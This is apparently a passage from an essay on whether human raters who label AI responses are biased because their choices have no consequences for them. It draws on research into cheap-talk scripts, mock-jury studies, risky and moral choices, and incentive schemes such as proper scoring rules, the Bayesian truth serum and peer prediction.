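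The simplest remedy is a short script, which economists call cheap talk, warning respondents that people tend to say they would pay more than they do and asking them to avoid this. According to Crane, such scripts closed 41% of the gap between stated and actual payments in Penn and Hu's data. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a later review of 67 studies, found that they lowered stated values by about 20%. The two estimates are closer than they appear, because the first is a percentage of the gap and the second is a percentage of the stated value. If people say $20 but pay $10, closing 41% of the gap lowers the stated amount to $15.90, and a 20% cut lowers it to $16.

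Results vary a great deal between individual studies. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined 12 studies that had tested a script and published its wording. Three found the script effective, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't help. Penn and Hu suggest that results vary partly because a script does more when there is more bias to remove. In one of the five studies where the script didn't help, which was about mandarin oranges, the researchers found no bias in the first place.

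Researchers can also ask people how sure they are and count only the confident yeses. Crane reports that this closed 99% of the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Estimates by Atozou and colleagues imply that it would reduce a hypothetical-to-real ratio of 2 to about 1.05, while a warning would reduce it to about 1.5. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because researchers choose how confident a yes has to be, and a strict enough cutoff can always remove the excess. Even when the number of yeses matches the number in real choices, some may come from people who would say no if the choice were real.

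Neither remedy is easy to apply to preference labels. A rater who only says which answer is better gives no amount to scale down, so a warning would have to name the feature that raters overvalue, such as a warm tone. Asking raters how sure they are could help developers discard guesses, much as Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences in 2022. It would probably not remove the label favoring the brisk letter to the landlord, since that rater likely felt quite sure.

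A third approach is to make the answers influential, which requires neither a warning nor a cutoff. Crane estimates that this closes 95% of the gap, though some researchers who use it do little more than stress the importance of honest answers. Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, tested it more thoroughly in a field experiment on public goods. The choices ranged from those that committed participants to pay to those with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without having to pay, provided they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

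In theory, even a tiny chance of influence should be enough to make people answer truthfully. Carson, Groves and List told participants in a field experiment the chance that their vote would be binding. The results supported the theory, with votes much the same at every chance above zero, but none of those chances was nearly as low as one in a thousand. Survey respondents, by contrast, have to guess how much influence they have, and may treat a small chance as none. People who believe that surveys influence policy may also differ from sceptics in other ways, so something other than that belief might make their answers more truthful.

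An honest explanation might have made a difference for Katya, who didn't know which company would use her labels. But most of these experiments measure whether people say yes too often or name too high a price. They don't show whether people who believe they have influence give different weight to warmth or accuracy. Influence can also lead people to manipulate the result. Haghani and colleagues cite a choice experiment in which respondents misrepresented their preferences to sway the decision.

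### Risky choices and reasoning errors

Answer A is a gamble for the tenant, who may get the heating repaired quickly or may lose the flat. If people are more willing to gamble when the consequences fall on someone else, or on nobody, raters could favour risky advice.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. In one choice, the safer gamble was equally likely to pay $2 or $1.60, and the riskier one was equally likely to pay $3.85 or 10 cents. The riskier gamble paid slightly more on average, about $1.98 against $1.80. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the amounts by 20, 50 or 90. When they multiplied by 20, the safer gamble in this choice paid $40 or $32, and the riskier one paid $77 or $2.

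People chose much as they had with the small amounts when the large ones were imaginary, but became far more cautious when they were real. Critics pointed out that participants had made the choices in a fixed order, so earlier rounds might have affected later ones. Holt and Laury repeated the experiment without this problem in 2005 and found the same basic pattern. People seem to weigh a large risk differently when they really face it, and a general readiness to say yes can't explain that difference.

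Other experiments did not find this effect. In *Framing Decisions*, Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner (2002) compared imaginary and real choices between sure and risky outcomes and found no difference, with small or large payoffs. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) also found that people made about the same number of safe choices on Holt and Laury's list with real and imaginary money. The effect may depend on the task and the amounts, and none of these experiments involved stakes close to losing a flat.

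Older reviews found that real stakes often change answers. In *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, Fitzgerald (2024) counts 36 studies comparing real with hypothetical stakes in one review. The stakes shifted the typical result on at least one measure in 26 of them. Another review covered 31 studies, and in virtually all of them real stakes brought answers closer to the values that theory predicted. Less scatter is useful, but collecting more labels can achieve the same thing.

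Fitzgerald's main point is that most studies that find no difference compare average answers, and equal averages can hide a large change in how people respond to a particular feature. Suppose raters who earn a bonus for accuracy choose an answer 40% of the time in its plain version and 50% of the time when it contains flattery. Without the bonus, they choose it 30% and 60% of the time. The average is 45% in both cases, so the bonus appears to have no effect, but flattery adds 30 percentage points without the bonus and only 10 with it.

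Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had varied both the stakes and some other condition. Comparing averages between hypothetical and real stakes often led to a different conclusion from comparing the other condition's effects, and sometimes the two differences had opposite signs. The relevant quantity for preference labels is the effect of features such as flattery, so an experiment on raters would have to vary both the stakes and the flattery.

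In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large enough bonus would make people reason correctly. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In some, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong; in others, people ignore background statistics or let an irrelevant number pull their estimates towards it. Some students could earn no bonus, some an ordinary one, and some more than a month's income.

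The very large bonus made students spend about 40% more time on the problems. Their answers improved slightly or not at all, and the errors remained common in every task. Haghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in a choice experiment by Luchini and Watson, who told participants what each feature was worth, so that one option was objectively the most profitable. Participants still didn't choose it reliably, and real money didn't make their choices more reliable.

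These results fit the suspicion that a bonus would make raters work harder but wouldn't correct the mistakes they share. They don't rule out that bonuses would help raters who can look things up, because the Nairobi students had only their own reasoning to rely on.

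## Jury studies and experiments on deciding for other people

The economic experiments mostly asked people about things they would pay for or use themselves. Raters, like jurors, make judgments whose consequences fall on somebody else. If a jury convicts the wrong person, it is the defendant who goes to prison. Jurors receive the same small fee whether the verdict is right or wrong, and they seldom learn whether the defendant really did it. In negligence cases they do know that harm occurred, which can distort their view of whether anyone should have foreseen it. Jurors do have influence, however, because their verdict determines the outcome.

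Psychologists study juries mainly through mock trials, in which volunteers read or watch a case and reach a verdict that affects nobody. Mock jurors are otherwise in much the same position as real ones, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of influence over the outcome than the juicer experiment did.

American courts have tended to assume that people decide differently when their verdict has real consequences. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the Supreme Court discounted several mock-jury studies of death-penalty cases partly because the participants were not deciding "the fate of an actual capital defendant". Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, looked for studies that had tested this assumption directly and found five, none more recent than 1986.

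### Five tests

Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel ran the most realistic jury experiment, published in 1974, in a federal court in Illinois. Three juries sat in the courtroom for the whole of each of ten criminal trials: the real jury, a random sample of the jury pool, and a group of people the lawyers had rejected. All the jurors received the standard fee, and each jury deliberated in a separate room, but the experimental jurors knew that their verdicts would have no effect. The experimental juries tended to convict more often than the real juries. Perhaps jurors demand more proof when someone may go to prison. But ten trials is a very small sample, and the lawyers had kept people they distrusted off the real juries, so the juries may have differed before the trials began.

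Wilson and Donnerstein (1977), in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, found in all three of their experiments that people convicted more often when they thought the case was real. Participants judged a student accused of stealing an exam and passing on the questions. Some believed they were deciding what would happen to the student, and others knew they were taking part in research on juries.

In 1979, Norbert Kerr and colleagues tried harder to make a case look genuine. They told students that someone at a nearby campus was accused of destroying university property, and that heavy publicity had forced the university to move the hearing. A man introduced as co-chairman of the committee on student discipline reminded the jurors how important their task was. An accomplice posing as a juror withdrew after saying she had read about the case in the campus newspaper. Other students knew they were only playing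 jurors in an old case. The two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly before or after deliberation. The groups also recommended similar sentences, deliberated for about as long and required about as much proof.

In the same year, David Suggs and John Berman asked students what penalty a plagiarist should receive. They told some that the case was hypothetical and that the study was about attitudes to cheating. They told others that the head of department had a real case to deal with and would carefully consider students' opinions, though those opinions might not settle the matter. On average, the two groups chose equally severe penalties.

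Martin Kaplan and Sharon Krupa (1986) had students judge a classmate accused of cheating in an exam that all of them had taken. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, the range of penalties, whether the jurors or someone in authority would choose the penalty, and whether the jurors believed that their verdict was binding. Believing that the verdict was binding had no overall effect, but it led to more convictions when the evidence was weak and the jurors controlled the punishment.

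Real consequences went with fewer convictions in one test, more in another, and no overall difference in three. If real consequences reliably made people harsher or more lenient, these results should agree more.

All four university experiments relied on deception, and students who sign up with a psychology department for course credit have good reason to be suspicious. According to Bornstein and McCabe, the researchers checked for this with varying care:

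| Test | Group deliberation | Signs that participants believed the case was real |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Donnerstein | No | None reported |
| Kerr and colleagues | Yes, up to 45 minutes | 7 of 108 were suspicious or confused, but said they had treated the case as genuine |
| Suggs and Berman | No | 30% had no doubt, 53% some doubt and 15% strong doubt; 1% were sure it was not real |
| Kaplan and Krupa | No | Three participants saw through the story, but the researchers may have asked only for general comments |

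Suggs and Berman also asked the students in the supposedly real case whether they doubted that their opinions would have any impact, and 64% said yes. If those students behaved as though the case were hypothetical, the experiment would show only 36% of the true effect of influence, so a real difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 3.6. The loss was probably smaller, because people can doubt that their answers count without ruling it out. Still, when most participants have such doubts, finding no average difference is weaker evidence that influence has no effect. Developers who tell raters that their labels matter could meet the same doubt.

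The experiment by Kerr and colleagues is better evidence that influence makes little difference to verdicts. Before deliberating, the people who believed the hearing was real rated their decision as significantly more important for the defendant than the mock jurors did, so the cover story had worked. Believing it still didn't change what they decided. But 108 people make only eighteen juries of six or nine of twelve, too few to detect anything but a large difference in group verdicts.

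Jury researchers regard the lack of deliberation in three of the tests as a serious weakness. Bornstein and McCabe cite an estimate that deliberation overturns the majority's initial preference in about one trial in ten. Raters usually work alone, so the tests without deliberation are closer to their situation in this respect. A larger difference is that every case in the five tests was about punishing someone, which raters don't do. Whatever makes a person hesitate to send a stranger to prison may not affect a rater choosing between two letters to a landlord.

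### How much proof to demand

Kaplan and Krupa suspected that real consequences might make some jurors harsher and others more lenient because the penalties differed. The defendants in Illinois faced criminal convictions, while the student accused of stealing the exam faced at worst university discipline. Kaplan and Krupa's own results suggested another explanation, that the jurors, who had all sat the exam, may have resented the idea of someone getting through it by cheating.

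Decision theory gives a way to state both explanations. A juror who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should convict when the probability of guilt is above

harm of convicting an innocent person / (harm of convicting an innocent person + harm of acquitting a guilty one).

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If real consequences make a wrongful conviction feel ten times worse and a wrongful acquittal five times worse, the threshold rises to 90 / (90 + 5), about 95%, and convictions fall. If the acquittal feels ten times worse and the conviction five times, the threshold drops to 45 / (45 + 10), about 82%, and convictions rise.

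MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, replied to Bornstein and McCabe that there is no particular reason to expect a real trial to worsen one mistake by a larger factor than the other. A real trial makes both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse. If it makes both a hundred times worse, the threshold for conviction goes from 9 / (9 + 1) to 900 / (900 + 100), which is still 90%, so mock jurors should demand the same amount of proof as real ones.

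This applies to the tenant's question, where bad advice to withhold rent could lead to eviction and bad advice to keep paying could mean more weeks without heating. A rater who will suffer neither may take both harms less seriously and still balance them correctly. The label will be wrong only if the rater discounts one harm more than the other. That could easily happen if the rater can imagine a cold flat more easily than a court summons, and an honest effort to weigh both sides would not prevent it.

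Experiments that vary the severity of penalties are an indirect test, since a heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse. Neil Vidmar found in 1972 that mock jurors acquitted most often when their only choices were not guilty and first-degree murder. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues objected in 1994 that such studies had changed the charge but not the evidence, although a more serious charge often requires more proof. When they made the required proof equal across charges, they found no sign that heavier penalties reduced convictions. Even a clear effect of severity might not show how influence matters because, as Bornstein and McCabe point out, going from no consequences to some may be a different kind of change from going from small consequences to large ones.

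### Which evidence counted

Mock and real jurors could convict equally often and still judge differently. Economic experiments have found groups with similar averages that responded differently to a particular feature of the task, and something like this happened in the plagiarism study. Suggs and Berman gave some students mitigating testimony, either from the accused or from someone else. Students who thought the case was real recommended lighter penalties when they heard it. Neither the testimony nor its source or credibility made a reliable difference to students who thought the case was hypothetical.

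Wilson and Donnerstein report a similar contrast in their first experiment. Whether the accused student had an attractive or unattractive character affected verdicts among people who knew the case was hypothetical, but not among those who believed it was real. It did affect the punishment both groups recommended. In the second experiment, physical attractiveness had no effect on either group.

Bornstein and McCabe's summary table nevertheless lists no interaction for this study, meaning no finding that consequences changed the effect of another factor. Both accounts could be correct, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when chance could explain the difference between the groups. Suppose a case has either a likeable or an unlikeable defendant, and 50 mock jurors and 50 jurors who believe the case is real judge each version. The mock jurors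 convict the likeable defendant 40% of the time and the unlikeable one 62% of the time. The other jurors convict them 62% and 70% of the time. The mock jurors' gap of 22 points is statistically significant, and the other group's gap of 8 points is not. But the gaps differ by 14 points, with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The finding about character is therefore only suggestive.

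Belief in real consequences seems to have brought people closer to what a good juror would do in two respects. Someone setting a penalty ought to consider mitigating testimony, and someone deciding whether a student stole an exam ought to pay little attention to whether the student is likeable. In Wilson and Donnerstein's third experiment, people who thought the case was real also scored higher on recall of the evidence. These results fit the theory that inattentive raters rely on superficial cues.

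In Kaplan and Krupa's study, by contrast, students convicted more readily on weak evidence when they thought the verdict was binding and could choose the punishment themselves. This is hard to see as an improvement, because the students had a personal grievance as well as influence. A landlord rating housing advice would be in a similar position.

None of these studies can show which verdicts were correct. Researchers can compare a radiologist's diagnosis with what a surgeon finds, but MacCoun observes that if we had an independent way to find out who was guilty, we probably wouldn't need trials to establish the facts. Jury researchers can show that two groups of jurors disagree, or that one group departs from a rule of sound reasoning, but usually not that one group was right more often.

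### A difference of degree

MacCoun doubts that consequences matter in a way that should worry jury researchers. The most obvious way they could matter is by making real jurors try harder. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory of persuasion, people who lack the motivation or ability to examine an argument rely on cues such as the speaker's looks or the number of points made, while motivated people pay more attention to the quality of the arguments. But most experiments on the theory used advertisements, and MacCoun thinks judging a trial is interesting enough to hold people's attention without further incentive. In one mock-jury study, even participants with little inclination to think hard responded to the quality of the arguments.

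Others have also noticed that mock jurors take the job seriously. The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* cites evidence that they can be conscientious and find it stressful to choose a verdict. Bornstein and McCabe say that deliberations about imaginary parties can become quite heated.

MacCoun adds that even very large payments have had no consistent effect on the quality of decisions in absorbing tasks. Bornstein and McCabe cite some of the same research as evidence that incentives have robust effects on behaviour. The two claims are compatible because payment can change behaviour without improving decisions. The students in Nairobi worked longer for a month's income, but their answers were hardly any better.

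MacCoun concludes that mock and real jurors may differ in degree, giving the same evidence more or less weight, but that there is no compelling reason to expect a difference in kind. This is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a type of testimony affects juries at all, but much less so for someone training a reward model, because the model learns how much each feature of an answer counts. The hurried rater swayed by flattery differed from the attentive one only in degree, but that was enough to make the hurried rater prefer the worse answer.

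Raters may also find their work less absorbing than jurors do. A mock juror hears one dramatic story and may have to defend a verdict to other people. A contractor who has already compared three hundred pairs of answers that day probably pays attention more like someone glancing at advertisements. The evidence that people judge conscientiously even when their decisions have no effect comes from mock trials, which are unusually easy to care about.

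### Real trials and real jurors

Shadow juries like those in Illinois, which watch a real trial but don't decide it, could provide more evidence. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* (Ross, 2024) describes three such projects. Researchers in Oxford recruited people from the electoral roll to follow thirty trials, and published the work in 1974. Diamond and Zeisel's later article on the Illinois research covered twelve cases, and a Korean team published a similar experiment in 2013. In each project, the shadow jurors heard the evidence in court, then deliberated while the researchers recorded them.

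Ross recommends the method because it removes the actors and the abbreviated script, and because researchers can give different shadow juries different instructions in the same case. But shadow jurors still know that their verdict won't affect the defendant, a real person who may go to prison. This makes a shadow jury a fairly good model of a careful rater who reads a real user's question. Researchers can't learn much about any single case from one or two shadow juries per trial, as Ross acknowledges, so a firm comparison with real verdicts would require a great many trials.

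It is hard to learn about real jurors in other ways, as a British dispute over rape myths shows. These myths are false beliefs about how victims behave or what kinds of people commit rape. Cheryl Thomas of University College London surveyed people who had just served on juries in England and Wales, and concluded in 2020 that "hardly any jurors" believed such myths. Fiona Leverick's review of mock-jury research, from the same year, found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors do. The Scottish Government relied on Leverick's review, and later introduced a bill that would allow a pilot of rape trials without juries.

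The studies differ in too many other ways to show that people with influence reject rape myths while people without it fall for them. Ross notes that 28 of the review's 29 quantitative studies relating belief in rape myths to blaming the victim found a significant link, but none of the 29 included deliberation or a realistic trial. Of another 28 studies on reluctance to convict, 25 found a link and only two included deliberation. The review's better evidence comes from longer re-enactments with group discussion. A later study for the Scottish Government showed people an hour-long video of a trial and let them deliberate. Some voiced rape myths, but other jurors often challenged those claims.

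Thomas's survey has a different weakness. It asked jurors about their beliefs after the trial, and people may give a researcher the answer that sounds respectable. Although the jurors had influenced a real verdict, their survey answers had no consequences that they could feel, just as a mock verdict has none. The survey therefore shows what real jurors say they believe, but not what swayed them in the jury room.

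Thomas also argues that people who volunteer for mock juries are unlike those who have to serve, since 87% of real jurors said they would rather not have received the summons. Bornstein (1999), in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, reviewed 26 studies comparing students with other adults as mock jurors. Their verdicts differed in only five, usually because students were more lenient, and only two studies found that the groups responded differently to features of the case. But both groups had agreed to take part in research, so the studies don't show how volunteers differ from people who would rather not serve. Paid raters fall between volunteers and reluctant jurors, because they chose the work but many did so because they needed the money.

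The cleanest experiment would randomly assign people to make either a real or a hypothetical decision about the same case. Jury researchers can hardly ever do this. No judge would let them tell a real jury that its verdict was only an exercise, and telling a mock jury that its verdict is real requires a lie that many participants see through. AI developers could run the experiment without lying. A company could decide in advance to train on one batch of labels and discard another, tell raters truthfully which batch they were working on, and vary a feature of the responses, such as flattery, in both. If raters gave more weight to the warning about eviction in the batch that the company would use, then knowing that their labels had influence would have changed those labels in a way that matters.

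### Advising someone else

Jurors never have to choose what to do in the defendant's place, but advisers often imagine making the other person's choice, and patients ask their doctors, "What would you do?" In 2011, Peter Ubel, Andrea Angott and Brian Zikmund-Fisher tested whether doctors' answers to that question differ from their ordinary medical advice. They asked American primary care physicians to choose between treatments, telling some to imagine being the patient and others to imagine advising one.

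In one scenario, a patient with colon cancer could have either of two operations, each of which cured 80% of patients without complications. After the first, the remaining 20% died. After the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a lasting or unpleasant complication, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. Of the physicians choosing for themselves, 38% picked the operation with more deaths, but only 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. In a second scenario, about bird flu, a treatment lowered the overall risk of death but could itself kill or paralyse. 63% of physicians would have turned it down for themselves, but only 49% advised a patient to do so.

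Merely imagining the choice as their own therefore changed the physicians' judgment. Whether it improved their judgment depends on what the patient wants. Someone who would rather live with any of these complications than die should have the operation with fewer deaths. The physicians advising a patient recommended that operation more often, so their judgment was better by that standard. Physicians who pictured the colostomy as their own may have given too much weight to a small chance of something unpleasant, but they also know what such complications are like, and some may sincerely prefer the higher risk of death. The experiment can't show whether their choices reflected a bias or a considered preference.

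This makes it doubtful that telling raters to imagine they had asked the question would improve their judgment. A rater who pictures shivering in the tenant's flat may become more sympathetic to the brisk letter, just as the physicians who pictured a colostomy became more willing to risk death. Asking raters what they would recommend to a friend in the tenant's position might even produce a more careful label. Imagining the problem also doesn't give raters the missing facts about the tenant.

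In general, whether people choose for themselves or for someone else seems to make little difference to how much risk they take. A 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu combined more than a hundred comparisons and found that people took slightly more risk for others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. At that size, a randomly chosen person deciding for someone else would take more risk than a randomly chosen person deciding for themselves about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. The average covers many different situations, and in some of them people are more careful with other people's lives or money. A general tendency to take more risk for others is therefore unlikely to explain many bad labels, although it could tip a choice between two answers that were already close. The difference also doesn't show who chose better, since people can be too cautious with their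 own money or too bold with someone else's.

### Moral choices with real victims

Experiments on moral choices show larger gaps between hypothetical and real decisions. In a 2012 study, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people money that they could keep or give up to spare another person painful electric shocks. People facing the real choice kept far more of the money than people who only read about it said they would. In a second study, as the researchers added detail about the situation to the hypothetical version, the answers moved closer to what people really did.

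Most of us would say the imagined choices were better. When the consequences were real, the person choosing was tempted because they profited from someone else's pain. A rater earns the same whichever answer about the rent they choose, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in preference labels. The effect of added detail may be more likely to apply to these labels. A developer can't make the rater face the tenant's problem, but could often provide more detail about the tenant's circumstances, such as the city, the lease and any earlier letters.

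In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested a choice from which participants had nothing to gain. They showed some people two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, and said that the five would soon receive a painful but harmless shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, whatever the person chose. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those given a hypothetical version said they would. People's answers to a separate set of hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who pressed the real button.

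Participants in this experiment gained and lost nothing themselves, and the consequences fell entirely on the mice, so their position was closer to a rater's than in the experiment with money. But there is no agreed right answer. Real consequences improved the decision if the total amount of pain is what counts, but made it worse if it is wrong to harm one animal to spare others. Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene objected in a commentary the following year that such dilemmas are mainly used to study how people think, so a failure to predict behaviour counts little against them. This objection does not apply to reward models, because developers train them to predict what people would prefer.

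A reward model trained on the hypothetical answers would still have ranked the two options in the same order as people's real choices. It would score pressing the button about 0.7 higher than leaving it alone if trained on the hypothetical answers (66% in favour), and about 1.7 higher if trained on the real choices (84%). The same 18-point shift would have reversed the order if 41% had imagined pressing the button and 59% had actually pressed it.

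## Payment schemes that reward truthful answers

A developer can't make hired raters bear the consequences a tenant would face, but it can change how they are paid. Economists have designed many payment schemes to reward honest answers. They call a scheme incentive-compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully. But schemes differ in what they count as truthful, and in practice a scheme may reward taking care or agreeing with others rather than being right. A rater could then earn well even if the tenant lost the flat.

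### Making a stated value count

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, measures how much something is worth to a person. The person states the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The person must buy at that price if it is no higher than the amount they stated; otherwise, there is no sale.

Suppose someone values a mug at $6 and the price can be anything from zero to $10. If they say $8 and the price comes out at $7, they have to buy the mug and lose $1. If they say $4 and the price is $5, they miss out on a $1 gain. Saying $6 avoids both mistakes. Bidding low can't get them a better deal, because the bid decides only whether they buy, not what they pay.

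Small lies cost little, however. Saying $8 instead of $6 matters only if the price lands between the two, which happens 20% of the time. The loss in those cases averages $1, so the lie costs 20 cents on average. Saying $7 would cost 5 cents on average. People also have to understand the procedure, and Timothy Cason and Charles Plott showed in 2014 that they often don't.

A more basic problem is that a hired rater has no use for either letter to the landlord, so the rater's truthful bid for each is zero. The procedure could reveal how much a better letter is worth to the tenant, but not which letter the rater thinks is better for the tenant.

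Many of the economic experiments carried out one randomly chosen decision, which relies on similar logic. Only the chosen decision has any effect, so participants do best to treat each decision as though it were the only one. Carrying out all of them would make one choice affect another, because someone who has just bought a juicer has little use for a second.

The drawback is that each choice has less effect on the rater's expected pay. If a company pays for one comparison in 300, drawn at random, the bonus needed to make six extra minutes worthwhile rises from $7.50 to $2,250.

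### Paying for accurate probabilities

A company could instead ask raters how likely the tenant is to receive an eviction notice after following Answer A, and later find out whether one arrived. It would need a payment formula that doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose it pays $10 times the stated probability if the notice arrives, and $10 times the stated probability of no notice if it doesn't. A rater who believes the chance of a notice is 80% can expect to earn $6.80 by answering 80%, but $8 by answering 100%.

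A proper scoring rule is a formula under which honesty has the highest expected payoff. The quadratic rule, for example, pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't, where q is the stated probability. If the respondent really believes the probability is p, the expected payoff works out as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The respondent can change only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. People who dislike risk may still shade their answers towards 50%, because that makes the payment less uncertain. A newer version, the binarized scoring rule, therefore pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

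Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the newer rule on students in Pittsburgh. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants had to say how likely it was to be red. They didn't have to work anything out, because the experimenters had told them the probability. The prize was $8. When the true probability was 80%, the rule gave these chances of winning:

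| Stated probability of red | Chance if red | Chance if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All participants heard that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning. One group also learned how the rule worked and saw the chances for red and blue on the screen as they moved a slider. This group misreported the probability 41.5% of the time. A second group had the same information plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance, and misreported 32.5% of the time, though the improvement could be due to random variation. A third group, which got no numbers beyond the size of the prize, misreported 21.7% of the time. The gap between the first and third groups was wider when the true probability was not 50%, with misreporting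 rates of 52.8% and 20.3%.

The table suggests why. Saying 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. This seems worthwhile to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning either way. The mistake also cost only 8 cents on average, because it lowered the overall chance of winning the $8 prize by one percentage point. In another group, which learned its chances only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

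Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, using the rule to ask people how they thought they had ranked. Without the details, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, but the difference disappeared when participants were given them.

Every group faced the same payments and only the explanation differed, so these results don't show that paying for accuracy is useless. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people reported their beliefs better with incentives than without. But their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of this kind discourage honest reports. A company that used a scoring rule might do better to tell raters truthfully that honesty pays and offer the formula on request.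 Only one of the 60 people in the group without details asked for it.

Of the schemes economists have proposed, scoring rules come closest to rewarding raters for accurately predicting what will happen to the tenant. To use them, the company has to find out what happened, and it can learn only the result of the advice the tenant followed. If the tenant followed Answer B, nobody will know whether Answer A would have led to eviction.

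### Scoring answers against other people's

Usually the company has no outcome to check. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes for this situation, which pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest, output agreement, pays two raters whenever they choose the same answer.

Its weakness is that raters profit from guessing what others will say. The Noisy Channel's *pluralistic ignorance and bayesian truth serum* (2010) describes how most members of a group can hold an opinion but vote against it because they wrongly think the others disagree. Each is following the best strategy given that belief. If most raters privately prefer the cautious answer to the tenant but expect their colleagues to like the warm one, they may all choose the warm one and collect the payment.

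Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a way around this in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The scheme pays for accurate predictions, and it pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share).

An unpopular answer can therefore earn more than a popular one. Honesty should pay because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose raters begin by thinking it equally likely that 60% of them prefer Answer B or that only 20% do. A rater who prefers B takes this as a sign that many others do too. By Bayes' rule, this rater now considers the 60% case 75% likely and predicts a share of 50% for B. A rater who prefers A considers it 33% likely and predicts a share of 33%. If everyone is honest, the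 scores come out as follows, using ordinary averages and natural logarithms (Prelec's formula averages the predictions slightly differently):

| Raters who prefer B | Average prediction for B | Score for choosing B | Score for choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | +0.33 | −0.35 |
| 20% | 37% | −0.61 | +0.23 |

The rater who prefers B expects about 0.09 from choosing B and −0.20 from choosing A. The rater who prefers A expects 0.04 from choosing A and −0.30 from choosing B. Both therefore do best by answering honestly, provided the other raters do too.

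The peer truth serum is a simpler relative that collects only answers. It pays a rater for matching a colleague, and pays more when the matching answer is less common. If 20% of raters usually choose the cautious answer and 80% the warm one, a match might pay 1/0.2 = 5 points for the cautious answer and 1/0.8 = 1.25 points for the warm one. Suppose a rater finds the cautious answer better this time, and so estimates a 40% chance that a colleague will choose it. Choosing it earns 0.40 × 5 = 2 points on average, compared with 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 for the warm answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which tries these schemes as training rewards for language models, notes that no scheme that collects only answers can guarantee honesty for every set of beliefs. The peer truth serum works only for people whose own opinion shifts their expectations of colleagues' answers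 in the right way, and the researchers did not check whether this held for their models.

Schemes of this kind are called peer prediction. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) describes them as scoring people on how their answers correlate with those of their peers. One version takes how often two raters agree on the same comparison and subtracts how often their answers match across different comparisons. If both raters always pick whichever answer appears first, both rates are 100%, so they score 0. If each independently finds the better answer 80% of the time, and that answer is equally likely to appear first or second, they agree on 68% of shared comparisons and match on 50% of different ones, for a score of 0.18.

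These calculations use average scores, but a rater may care about something else. Suppose honest work reliably earns 6 points, while a trick earns 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. Honest work has the higher average, but a rater who needs 8 points for a bonus can only get it with the trick. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for schemes in which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. They found that no existing scheme naturally did this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible answers, as with most preference labels.

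Experiments with online workers give these ideas some support. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested social and financial incentives on workers doing a content-analysis task. Workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think ahead about their peers' responses and also tied money to the result. Most other incentives had weak effects. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States under every scheme, so the choice of raters may matter as much as the payment scheme. The truth serum also asks raters to think about their peers, so part of any benefit could come from that rather than from its scoring formula.

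*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum on tasks in which workers shared a bias, so hiring more workers would not have helped. The scheme corrected the bias and, in the best case, raised accuracy by up to 80%. Those workers could presumably see the right answer if they made the effort, whereas raters who compare two letters to a landlord may have nothing in front of them that shows the risk of eviction.

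### When agreement rewards a shared mistake

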